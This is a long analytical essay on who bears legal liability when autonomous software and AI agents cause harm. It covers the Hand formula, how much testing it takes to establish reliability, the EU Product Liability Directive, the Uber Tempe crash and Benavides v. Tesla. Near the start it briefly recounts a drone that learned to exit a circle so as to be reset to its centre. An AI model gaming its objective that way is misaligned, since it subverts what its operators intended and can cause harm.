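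Autonomy does make strange failures more likely to cause harm. In one case he discusses, researchers trained a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and put it back in the middle, so it learned that the quickest way to the centre was to leave the circle. If the software had only advised a human with a joystick, the human would have seen that the advice made no sense, and would have been at fault if they had followed it.

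Even with advisory tools, a user often cannot tell which answer is wrong until someone gets hurt. Selbst therefore calls such errors functionally unforeseeable, though he accepts that they fit none of the existing legal categories. He argues that the alternative is strict liability, which would make users liable for every error, including those they could not have detected. He thinks courts are unlikely to choose it.

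The firm in the worked example does not know which task will fail, but it knows that on average one in 20,000 will, and the rate is all the Hand formula requires. The firm is therefore excused from spotting the failure, but not from precautions that work without spotting it, such as a limit on how much money the software can move. Herbosch likewise thinks that some legal writing exaggerates how unpredictable AI is, since for existing systems "the type of output is generally foreseeable".

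How foreseeable these failures are will also change over time. The tools that Selbst studied in 2020 each did one job, and he expected the kind of harm to become harder to foresee if AI became more autonomous and took on more functions. Both changes have now happened, with agents that write code, send emails and make payments. But he also noted that, paradoxically, users who know that a system might do anything may be able to foresee a wider range of harm. Users are also learning how agents fail. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that negligence may become more relevant to users as the dangers of agents become common knowledge, for example if agents become known for inserting security flaws at random. A user who knew that and kept using the agent could not claim that the next flaw was unforeseeable.

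Selbst says this learning may be slow because producers keep their failure data secret, systems that adapt to local data may each fail differently, and the technology may change again before courts have settled on a standard. But he also describes users who did learn. Staff in Duke University's hospital system developed new intuitions about a program for detecting sepsis after working with it for a while.

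Showing users how a system reaches its results can also restore their duty to monitor it, but only for errors that conflict with something they already know. Researchers found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because people with asthma notice breathing problems early and receive emergency treatment. A doctor who could see that the model relied on asthma would know that the rating made no medical sense, and failing to overrule it might then be malpractice. But if the model had linked pneumonia with skin cancer, she would not have known whether to believe it.

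### Reliance becomes reasonable

No court would expect a user to check a pocket calculator's answers by hand. Buiten and colleagues apply the same reasoning to autonomous devices, and they think the producer's instructions can help courts decide when a user may rely on one. Manuals for robot vacuum cleaners contain long safety instructions, and an owner who leaves one running unsupervised among small children is negligent. But if the producer promises that a product works fully autonomously when used as intended, some responsibility shifts from the user to the producer.

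Buiten and colleagues point out that a system that shares a task with a human is safer than the human alone only if the human supervises it properly. On this account, the duty to monitor should therefore stay demanding as long as the system needs a supervisor, and drop sharply once it no longer does.

Selbst also argues that if a hospital acted reasonably when it adopted a program, its doctors cannot later be unreasonable for missing errors that no human could detect. The doctors remain responsible for obvious errors.

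Common practice can strengthen the user's defence, because courts treat an industry's customs as evidence of reasonable care. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that where the law judges professionals by the opinion of their peers, the standard shifts as the profession adopts a tool. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also expects the meaning of "reasonable skill and care" to evolve where AI is involved. Such changes could strengthen the defence of a firm that stops reviewing a system's work when most others have stopped, or weaken the defence of a firm without the automatic checks that most others have installed.

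However, custom does not settle the question. In 1932 Judge Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Tug owners had not generally adopted radios, but he reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to take up a useful device. A court today could say the same about record-keeping, which few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey practised.

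### How long does it take to prove a system reliable?

Reliance is reasonable only if somebody has good evidence that the system works. Users can gather that evidence themselves by testing, but the better the system, the longer the test takes. Suppose a system fails once in n tasks on average, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it completes m tasks without a failure is

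(1 − 1/n)ᵐ ≈ e^(−m/n)

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in n tasks, a tester needs to see about 3n successes in a row. A system that fails once in n tasks has a (1 − 1/n)^m chance of completing m tasks without a failure, and that chance falls to 5% when m ≈ 3n.

| Claim to establish | Tasks needed without a failure | One user, 10,000 tasks a year | 100 such users together |
|---|---|---|---|
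| Fails less than once in 1,000 | 3,000 | About four months | About a day |
| Fails less than once in 20,000 | 60,000 | Six years | About three weeks |

Six years is longer than many firms keep a piece of software, and an update may restart the count because it can change how the system behaves. If the producer issues an update every three months, the user completes only 2,500 tasks between updates. A perfect record over those tasks shows only that failures are rarer than about one in 830.

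Testing is harder in practice, because these figures hold only if the system doesn't fail during the test and the tester would notice if it did. A single failure raises the number of tasks needed for the stronger claim from 60,000 to about 95,000. If the firm's reviewer catches only 40% of failures, the firm needs 150,000 tasks without a detected failure. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 20,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of passing the original test, so a user who insisted on a pass would reject many good systems.

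The Hand formula does not require such a long test. At $6 a check, testing the early version for 3,000 tasks costs $18,000, far less than the $500,000 of harm that version would cause in a year without review. Testing the later version for 60,000 tasks costs $360,000, but that version causes an average of only $25,000 of harm a year. Even if the test led to the removal of every failure, it would take more than 14 years to pay for itself.

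If 100 users shared the test, it would cost them $3,600 each and would be worthwhile if it prevented about 15% of one year's harm. Individual users rarely have a way to organise this, but the producer does, because it supplies all of them. Htin similarly argues that making a system easier to understand, which the producer can do once, costs less than having all the users supervise a system they cannot understand. These costs are a reason for the producer to do most of the testing, but they don't show that less testing is needed overall.

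Pooled results are useful only if the users do similar work. A program may do well in 99 hospitals and badly in the hundredth because it has a different scanner. A user should still run a short local trial. A user with 10,000 tasks a year would complete a 300-task trial in about 11 days. If none of the tasks fails, the user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100. The user would learn whether the system is badly suited to their work, but almost nothing about rare failures.

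Not every update requires everyone to start testing again. Htin describes US Food and Drug Administration guidance that lets the maker of a medical device plan changes in advance by setting out what it intends to change, how it will validate each change and what risks the changes carry. A hospital that receives a properly validated update has less reason to repeat its own trial, unless the update changes how the program handles that hospital's patients.

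### Severe harm and cheap monitoring

The firm in the worked example can stop reviewing the later version because a failure costs only $50,000. With the same inattentive reviewer, the firm would have to resume review under the Hand formula if a failure cost more than $300,000. If a failure would kill someone and a court puts the loss at $10 million, reviewing a task costs $6 and prevents $200 of expected harm.

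In most firms, some tasks are more dangerous than others. Suppose one task in 50 could cause $1 million of harm. Reviewing one of those tasks prevents $20 of harm on average, so the firm must review them even if it can ignore the rest. Greater reliability removes the duty to check everything but leaves a duty to find out which tasks are dangerous. But the severity of a harm doesn't justify a precaution that does nothing to prevent it. Htin's doctor, for example, gains nothing from a second look at the scan, even if the tumour is deadly.

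Some statutes require more than the Hand formula does. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes work health and safety legislation that requires an employer to adopt a suitable and available control unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. The Hand formula doesn't require an employer to spend $6 to prevent $1 of harm. But if a court set the threshold for gross disproportion at ten to one, an employer covered by such a law would still have to review the later version's work.

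Automated monitoring can also restore the duty by making precautions cheaper. Suppose a second program checks every task for 10 cents and flags 1% of them for human review, including half of the real failures. Reviewing the flagged tasks adds an average of 6 cents, for a total of 16 cents per task. The reviewer would see about 400 flags for every real failure flagged, and may well become careless. Even if they recognise only 40% of the failures that reach them, the checks and review together prevent an average of 50 cents of harm per task. Because this is more than the 16 cents they cost, the firm now has a duty to install the second program under the same formula by which it had no duty to have a person check every task.

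Financial regulators already impose duties like this, requiring automated filters on trades and automated monitoring of transactions, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. When regulators took action against the Australian bank Westpac and the casino company Crown, the lack of adequate automated systems was itself the breach. These regulatory duties show that the law can make a firm use a machine for monitoring that people could not do by hand, though not that an injured stranger could win damages for a missing monitor. *Law at the Speed of AI* also warns that a person may have to use a system and then answer for its results, even though one person can control only so much.

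Keeping a record of failures costs even less. At 10,000 tasks a year, the later version should fail about once every two years, so the chance of two or more failures within three months is less than 1%. Two failures in that time would be strong evidence that something had changed, perhaps because of an update. If the failure rate had gone back to one in 1,000, human review would again prevent far more than $6 of harm per task, but a firm that kept no record would not know that its duty to review had returned.

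### Duties that arise earlier

Precautions taken before a system starts work do not require anyone to watch it run. Suppose the early version acts too fast for anyone to review it, and each task causes an average of $50 of harm. If a task is worth only $30 to the firm, skipping it costs less than the harm it would cause, so the firm is negligent to use the software for it. The firm could also limit what the software may do. If those limits cap the possible harm at $5,000, the expected harm falls to $5 a task. Even a careful reviewer would prevent only $4 of that, so the $6 review becomes unnecessary.

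Herbosch, in *The diligent use of AI systems*, takes the same approach to liability, asking when the decision to use an AI system is itself diligent. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault For Autonomous Systems*, also look for fault before the accident. They accept that such systems are hard to make predictable, but say that the firms that develop and buy them have "great control" over how much they test the systems and how clearly they explain the systems' limits to one another. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog therefore attribute fault mainly to failures of testing and education, though a single buyer can do only a small part of the testing that a reliable system needs.

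Choosing to stop supervising can also count against a user. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that a user who has a meaningful way to review an agent's actions, but knowingly switches it to autonomous mode, may increase their comparative negligence, meaning the share of the fault that a court assigns to them. This proposal is part of a new framework, so it is not evidence that courts already reason this way.

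The best-known list of a user's duties comes from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the report of the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Operators, which usually means users, should have duties of care that include:

- choosing the right system for the task and for their own skills
- monitoring the system
- maintaining the system

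The group agrees that more advanced technology makes these duties harder to carry out, but does not conclude that operators owe less. It says operators should still bear the risk of lacking the necessary skills, and producers should have to design, describe and market their products so that operators can do what the law expects of them. The group adds that courts in many countries had already raised the duty of care so far that it was hard to distinguish from strict liability, and that new digital technologies often magnify such duties "even more".

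This contradicts the idea that duties shrink, but the group supports it with invented examples instead of decided cases. In one, a retailer keeps sending out delivery drones during a foreseeable storm, and a drone falls on a passer-by. In another, an airline buys a plane whose autopilot could, in very rare circumstances, cause a crash unless the pilot switches off part of the software. The airline must learn about the feature, monitor the plane, train its pilots and make sure they share their experience.

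Neither example involves a duty to monitor a system that needs no monitoring. The retailer was wrong to keep using the drones at all, and the airline's software still depended on a pilot. Buiten and colleagues rely on the same three duties and disagree with the group only when a user may reasonably expect full autonomy. Even then, they keep the duties to use the system properly and maintain it. The disagreement is therefore only about whether a user must keep monitoring a system that both its producer and its record suggest can be left alone.

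Training can be a duty too. US railway regulations require staff who work with automatic train control to learn its limits, so that they don't rely on it too much. Htin would likewise hold hospitals liable if they never gave staff practice in dealing with a diagnostic program's mistakes. Such training might help with errors that a doctor can recognise, but it cannot teach her to see tumours that are invisible to people.

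Moving the duty earlier also leaves injured people with less recourse, because a user who chose well is not at fault for an error that nobody could detect. Suppose the firm in the worked example chooses the later version carefully, runs the short trial, installs the automatic check and keeps a record of failures. At 10,000 tasks a year, the system will still harm someone about once every two and a half years, and that person will have no negligence claim against the firm.

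## Who bears the loss when the user took reasonable care?

Suppose the firm in the worked example looks after the plumbing in rented buildings, and its software shuts off and restores the water. The software restores the water to a flat where a plumber has left a pipe open, and the flood does $50,000 of damage to the home of the woman downstairs. She has no contract with the firm or the software's producer. If she cannot win a claim against anyone, she bears the loss herself, or her home insurer pays and spreads the cost over its customers' premiums.

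### Her claim against the firm

The firm owed the claimant reasonable care and she can prove the damage, so her claim depends on breach and causation. The firm chose the later version of the software and took every precaution the Hand formula requires, including the automatic check, so it did not breach its duty and her claim fails.

A careless firm may also escape liability. If it never installed the automatic check, it breached its duty, because the check prevents more harm than it costs. But she must also show that the check would probably have prevented the flood, and the check and its reviewer together stop only one failure in five. A court that applies this more-likely-than-not test will reject her claim. An expert could run the failed task through the check, but even if the check flagged it, there is only a 40% chance that the reviewer would have acted. Skipping the 300-task trial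 is even less likely to make the firm liable, since such a trial has about a 1.5% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 20,000 tasks.

If the firm had used the early version without review, the woman would have a good claim, because a careful reviewer would have caught 80% of its failures. The less effective a precaution is, the harder it is for an injured person to enforce the duty to take it, and a firm that understands this has little reason to pay for the check. Some American states address a similar problem in medicine by letting patients recover part of their loss when a doctor's negligence cost them a less-than-even chance of a cure. Under such a rule, the woman would receive 20% of her loss, or $10,000. Over many failures, the firm would pay an average of 50 cents a task, which equals the harm it causes by leaving out the check.

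### Her claims against the software and its producer

The software is not a legal person, so she cannot sue it or hold the firm vicariously liable for its mistake. If an employee had carelessly opened the same valve, the firm would owe her $50,000 even if it had trained him well. A firm that replaces the employee with software no longer has that liability.

Her remaining option is to claim against the producer. Because product liability is largely strict, she may not need to prove that the producer was careless. But she does have to show that the software counts as a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the flood and that the law covers her kind of loss. The flood alone does not prove a defect. Suppose plumbers make the same mistake once in 10,000 tasks and the software makes it half as often. An American court may require her to show that a safer design was feasible, which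 takes an expert with access to the code and the test results. Under European law, the test is how much safety people are entitled to expect, and a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect software that never fails. She would then bear the loss even though everyone agrees that the software caused it, which lawyers call a liability gap.

An English judge decided a similar case in 2001, brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags. The judge held that the infected bags were defective, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood and nobody had warned them otherwise. If a court reasoned the same way about software with a known failure rate, the woman would win. In later cases about artificial hips, English judges have been more willing to weigh a product's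 risks against its benefits, and under that approach she could lose.

Proving her case may also cost more than she can expect to win. Expert evidence might cost $40,000, for example, when she has only an even chance of winning $50,000. But if 100 firms like this one use the software, it harms about 50 people a year. If they knew about one another, they could share one expert's analysis for $800 each.

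### When more work means more harm

The woman's chances in court are a separate matter from how many people get hurt. The table shows the harm that remains after the firm has taken due care, but it leaves out the automatic check.

| Version | Tasks a year | Harm left per task | People harmed a year | Total harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with careful review | 10,000 | $10 | 2 | $100,000 |
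| Later, no review | 10,000 | $2.50 | 0.5 | $25,000 |
| Later, no review | 40,000 | $2.50 | 2 | $100,000 |
| Later, no review | 100,000 | $2.50 | 5 | $250,000 |

The firm has a smaller duty with the later version, and it causes less harm than with the early version as long as it runs fewer than 40,000 tasks a year. Above that, it causes more, reaching two and a half times as much at 100,000 tasks. Installing the automatic check would cut the later version's harm by a fifth and raise the break-even point to 50,000 tasks.

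Negligence law does little to restrain growth like this. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained why in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980). He separated the care someone takes each time they do something from how often they do it. Suppose a firm runs z tasks, which are worth u(z) to it in total. Due care costs c per task, and each task still causes an average harm of h. Under negligence the firm pays for the care but not for the remaining harm, so it keeps adding tasks until the next one is worth no more than the care:

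u′(z) = c

A firm that also had to pay for the harm would stop sooner, when

u′(z) = c + h

For the later version without the automatic check, c is close to zero and h is $2.50. If 60,000 of the firm's 100,000 tasks are worth $1 each to it, the firm gains $60,000 from them and strangers lose an average of $150,000.

In principle, a court could use the Hand formula to call those tasks negligent, since leaving one undone costs $1 and prevents $2.50 of harm. But Shavell argued that courts generally don't judge how much of an activity people undertake, because courts would have to know what the activity was worth to those people. A judge can find software unfit for a type of work, but would find it much harder to determine that a firm did 60,000 tasks too many.

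Strict liability would make the firm take the harm into account. But in Shavell's analysis, full compensation also gives potential victims less reason to cut back on their own activities when doing so would reduce the risk. That drawback hardly matters in the case of the woman downstairs, who could have avoided the flood only by living somewhere else.

Giving the software more tasks does not always increase the danger. If plumbers would otherwise have done the extra 90,000 tasks, they would have harmed nine people a year, while the software harms between four and five. But the people harmed by plumbers could often have recovered damages from the plumbers' employers.

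The number of uncompensated people can therefore rise even as the number of injuries falls. Suppose that half of the failures missed with the early version are due to careless slips by the reviewer, for which the firm is vicariously liable. One of the two people harmed each year is then compensated. The later version has no reviewer, so nobody is compensated. At 30,000 tasks a year, the later version harms an average of 1.5 people instead of two, but the number left uncompensated rises from one to 1.5.

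### Three cases from Beckers and Teubner

Beckers and Teubner illustrate the gap with three cases. The robo-advice case is a real one, the Hong Kong tycoon Samathur Li Ki-kan's lawsuit over the trading computer K1. They take it to show that if the humans have done their duty, "no one is liable for mere machine failure". But Li was a client, not a stranger, and Bloomberg reported in 2019 that he accused the investment firm of exaggerating what K1 could do. Ordinary law can deal with that complaint, because it is about what people told him.

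In the journalism case, an international group of journalists used software to sort and select documents for the Panama Papers, a real investigation into offshore companies. Beckers and Teubner imagine that the investigation accuses an innocent person and that nobody can tell whether the software or the journalists made the mistake. They argue that current law has no liability for a human and a machine acting together. However, a person who sues a newspaper for defamation does not usually need to know who or what introduced the error, because the newspaper is responsible for what it publishes. The difficulty is more serious where the law requires proof of carelessness and the software might have taken the careless step.

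In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. American prosecutors later pursued a trader, Navinder Sarao, for "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Beckers and Teubner accept that spoofing triggered the crash, but attribute most of the damage to trading algorithms that were programmed alike and reinforced one another. Each algorithm may have worked correctly, leaving no individual failure to sue over.

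A competing explanation of the crash involves a more familiar kind of user. In September 2010 the two US market regulators traced the fall largely to one investment fund's automated order to sell about $4.1 billion of futures. The fund had set its program to follow trading volume without regard to price or time. A price limit would have been an easy precaution, and a court could ask whether reasonable care required one. Even so, a trader who lost money in the chain reaction would struggle to show how much of the loss came from that order.

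The crash is therefore the strongest of the three examples, and the gap it shows is in causation more than in care. None of the three involves an injured stranger or a flooded home, the kinds of harm for which product liability is most useful.

### How much of the gap does product liability fill?

Beckers and Teubner acknowledge that most legal writers disagree with them. These writers treat autonomous software as a tool or product and expect existing law, especially product liability, to deal with the harm it causes. On this view, it is not alarming that a careful user escapes liability, because the injured person can seek compensation from the producer, which designed the software and can spread the cost over all its customers.

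Beckers and Teubner reply that product liability addresses the risks of programming, making and monitoring an algorithm. They think a user who delegates a decision to the algorithm takes on a separate risk. They also think product liability leaves considerable gaps. But their statement that nobody is liable when the humans have met their duties is too broad, because a producer can be strictly liable for a defect despite taking every care.

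The EU has chosen product liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853, adopted in 2024) replaces a 1985 law and describes liability without fault as the "sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern production. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The developer is also liable for defects that arise while it can still supply updates, including those caused by a missing security update.

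If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or, failing that, certain other firms in the supply chain. The aim is to ensure there is always one business in that chain to hold liable, according to the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*.

A user can also become a manufacturer, according to a European Parliament summary, by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. If the plumbing firm reworked the software for its own buildings, it might face strict liability for a defect, no matter how small its duty to monitor had become.

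### Proving a defect

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that courts can also require the evidence in an accessible and understandable form. This matters because a claimant like the woman downstairs could make little use of a million lines of server logs.

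The directive also allows courts to presume what she would otherwise have to prove, unless the producer shows the opposite.

| What the injured person establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The producer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use | Defect |
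| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The woman has a good chance of using the presumption about obvious malfunctions, because software that sends water into an open pipe has plainly gone wrong. A patient whose tumour a diagnostic program missed is in a weaker position, since even good programs miss some tumours. The patient would probably need the presumption about excessive difficulty, and would still have to show that a defect was likely. Evidence that an expert would have seen the tumour would help the patient, while evidence that the program makes fewer mistakes than doctors would help the producer.

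Her chances also depend on where she lives. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Covington & Burling, describes differences in the "development risk" defence, which protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries are keeping it, but Finland's draft law leaves it out. The defence could reopen part of the gap, because neither the producer nor a careful user would be liable for a failure nobody could have discovered. It should help producers less when the failure rate is known. In the hepatitis case, the judge refused to apply it because doctors already knew of the risk, even though they could not detect it in a particular bag.

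Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", though EU courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that. None of these aids to proof applies to a negligence claim against the user. The European Commission proposed similar help for fault-based claims in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### When and where the directive applies

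EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether standalone software was a product.

By late summer, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had adopted their laws, according to Reed Smith. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany followed in October, when its parliament passed the necessary law, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

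These delays matter to injured people because a directive binds governments, not private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, the woman could not rely on the directive against the producer. She could ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or try to recover her loss from the state.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive covers the flooded home, but a shopkeeper whose stock was ruined by the flood would have no claim, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes.

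The rule for data is stricter. If an AI agent deletes a stranger's family photographs, the directive covers the cost of recovering them, though there may be no loss to compensate if the owner has a free backup. The directive does not cover files that the owner also used for work, even occasionally. This excludes business records, which AI agents do much of their work with.

The directive also does not impose liability for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property or data. Privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either. Someone who loses a loan because a program misread their records, or a job because it discriminated against them, must rely on other laws.

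These exclusions rule out all three of Beckers and Teubner's cases, since K1 and the flash crash caused financial losses and the imagined newspaper story damaged a reputation. Each side is therefore right about different harms, because product liability may fill much of the gap when software injures someone or floods their home but very little when it loses their money.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, although a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. It does not count information as a product either. That rule is easy to apply to an e-book but harder to apply to a chatbot that tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, because the answer is information but the program that produced it is a product. Courts will have to decide which of them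 caused the harm.

### Software as a product in American courts

The United States has no equivalent statute, so judges decide mostly under state law whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible personal property, but extends the term to other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two mushroom pickers who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

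In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, made a similar distinction in a case about chatbots. A mother had sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with its characters. Conway allowed product liability claims to proceed over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expression within it. She was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested her reasoning.

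Other courts have been more cautious. In lawsuits accusing social media companies of addicting children, a federal judge in California examined each feature separately to decide whether it resembled a product. A California state judge rejected the product claims in a parallel set of cases but let negligence claims continue, and the first of those cases went to trial in early 2026. An American claimant may therefore have to argue at length that there is a product before reaching the question of a defect, whereas the EU directive settles that point in advance. The two systems are closer on purely financial losses, which American product liability law generally excludes too.

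Even when a court lets a software claim go ahead, the injured person may fail to prove a defect. In February 2026, a federal jury in Phoenix rejected two claims by a passenger who said an Uber driver had raped her. She had argued that Uber was negligent and that its app, which matched her with the driver, was defectively designed. She still won $8.5 million in damages because the wrongdoer was a person whom the jury found to be Uber's apparent agent, which made Uber liable for what he did.

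## What happened to drivers' duties as cars began to drive themselves?

The duty to monitor is easiest to trace in driving, because the SAE levels describe what the human does at each step and several countries have passed laws for particular steps. At level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed, the driver still owes other people full attention. At level 3, some legislatures have reduced this duty. Whether injured people lose out as a result depends on who else must pay, and Germany, Austria and Great Britain differ sharply from most of the United States on this.

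### The last six seconds in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was supposed to be watching the road when Uber's test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
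|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Elaine Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
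| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the human time to take over, but nothing alerted the human when it began. When it ended, the software could not prevent the crash within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

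Uber required Vasquez to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and banned phone use. The camera facing her showed that while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip.

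The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving. Boredom after a long stretch of monitoring explains little of her distraction, because she started streaming before the car reached a public road, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue.

Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer who stood near Herzberg's path in dark clothing with a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, a distance that takes nearly 10 seconds to cover at 45 mph. Spotting someone was easier in the test than on the night of the crash because the driver knew to look. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

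### What Uber removed and what it failed to provide

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, a safeguard that did not depend on anyone's attention. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the system might have avoided her less often in reality.

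Until autumn 2017, Uber also had a second person in the passenger seat, who used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then removed this person, replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Although the second person's main task was not to watch the driver, the driver would have found it much harder to stream a television show with a colleague in the next seat.

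Camera recordings could also have helped Uber monitor its operators. The company already filmed them, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

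When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, kept Volvo's braking system on and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. Its engineers had solved the radar problem by changing frequencies. In a simulation of the crash, newer software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. These changes show that better precautions were possible, though American courts generally do not admit later improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

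The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. A federal statute bars the use of its reports in damages claims, so these findings would not have settled a civil case.

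In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Some critics see her as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a whole system fails. Her duty to monitor had not shrunk, even though the company had made it harder to perform.

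### A dropped phone in Key Largo

Vasquez was an employee testing an experimental car. The leading case about an ordinary customer is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the agreed and disputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

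George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, a level 2 system that steers within the lane and keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee overrode the speed control by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

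McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He also testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. Those facts plainly show that he breached his duty, without any need for a theory of automation.

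The case against Tesla concerned what the company had done, or failed to do, about drivers like him. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

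McGee had also been misusing Autopilot. In three months of ownership he received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew the feature because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on using it. He had already had one strikeout on the fatal trip and was one warning short of another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. It had better information about his poor monitoring than any passenger, police officer or insurer could have had.

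Tesla's public statements also mattered. Two days before the crash, chief executive Elon Musk predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety", and compared human drivers to lift operators. He was arguing that monitoring becomes pointless once a machine is reliable enough. McGee's car still needed a driver who watched the road, though the argument may be right for some future car. No evidence showed that McGee had heard Musk's remarks, but he probably watched online videos about the car, including one that showed Tesla's drivers using it hands-free.

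Tesla had a serious argument against causation. People dropped phones and ran that stop sign before Autopilot existed. Mary Cummings, an expert for the claimants, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. The claimants' experts also accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. The parties agreed that McGee was better able than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

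### How the jury divided the damages

Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation in June 2025, but let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. On 1 August the jury found Tesla liable on both grounds. It assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the claimants, according to CBT News.

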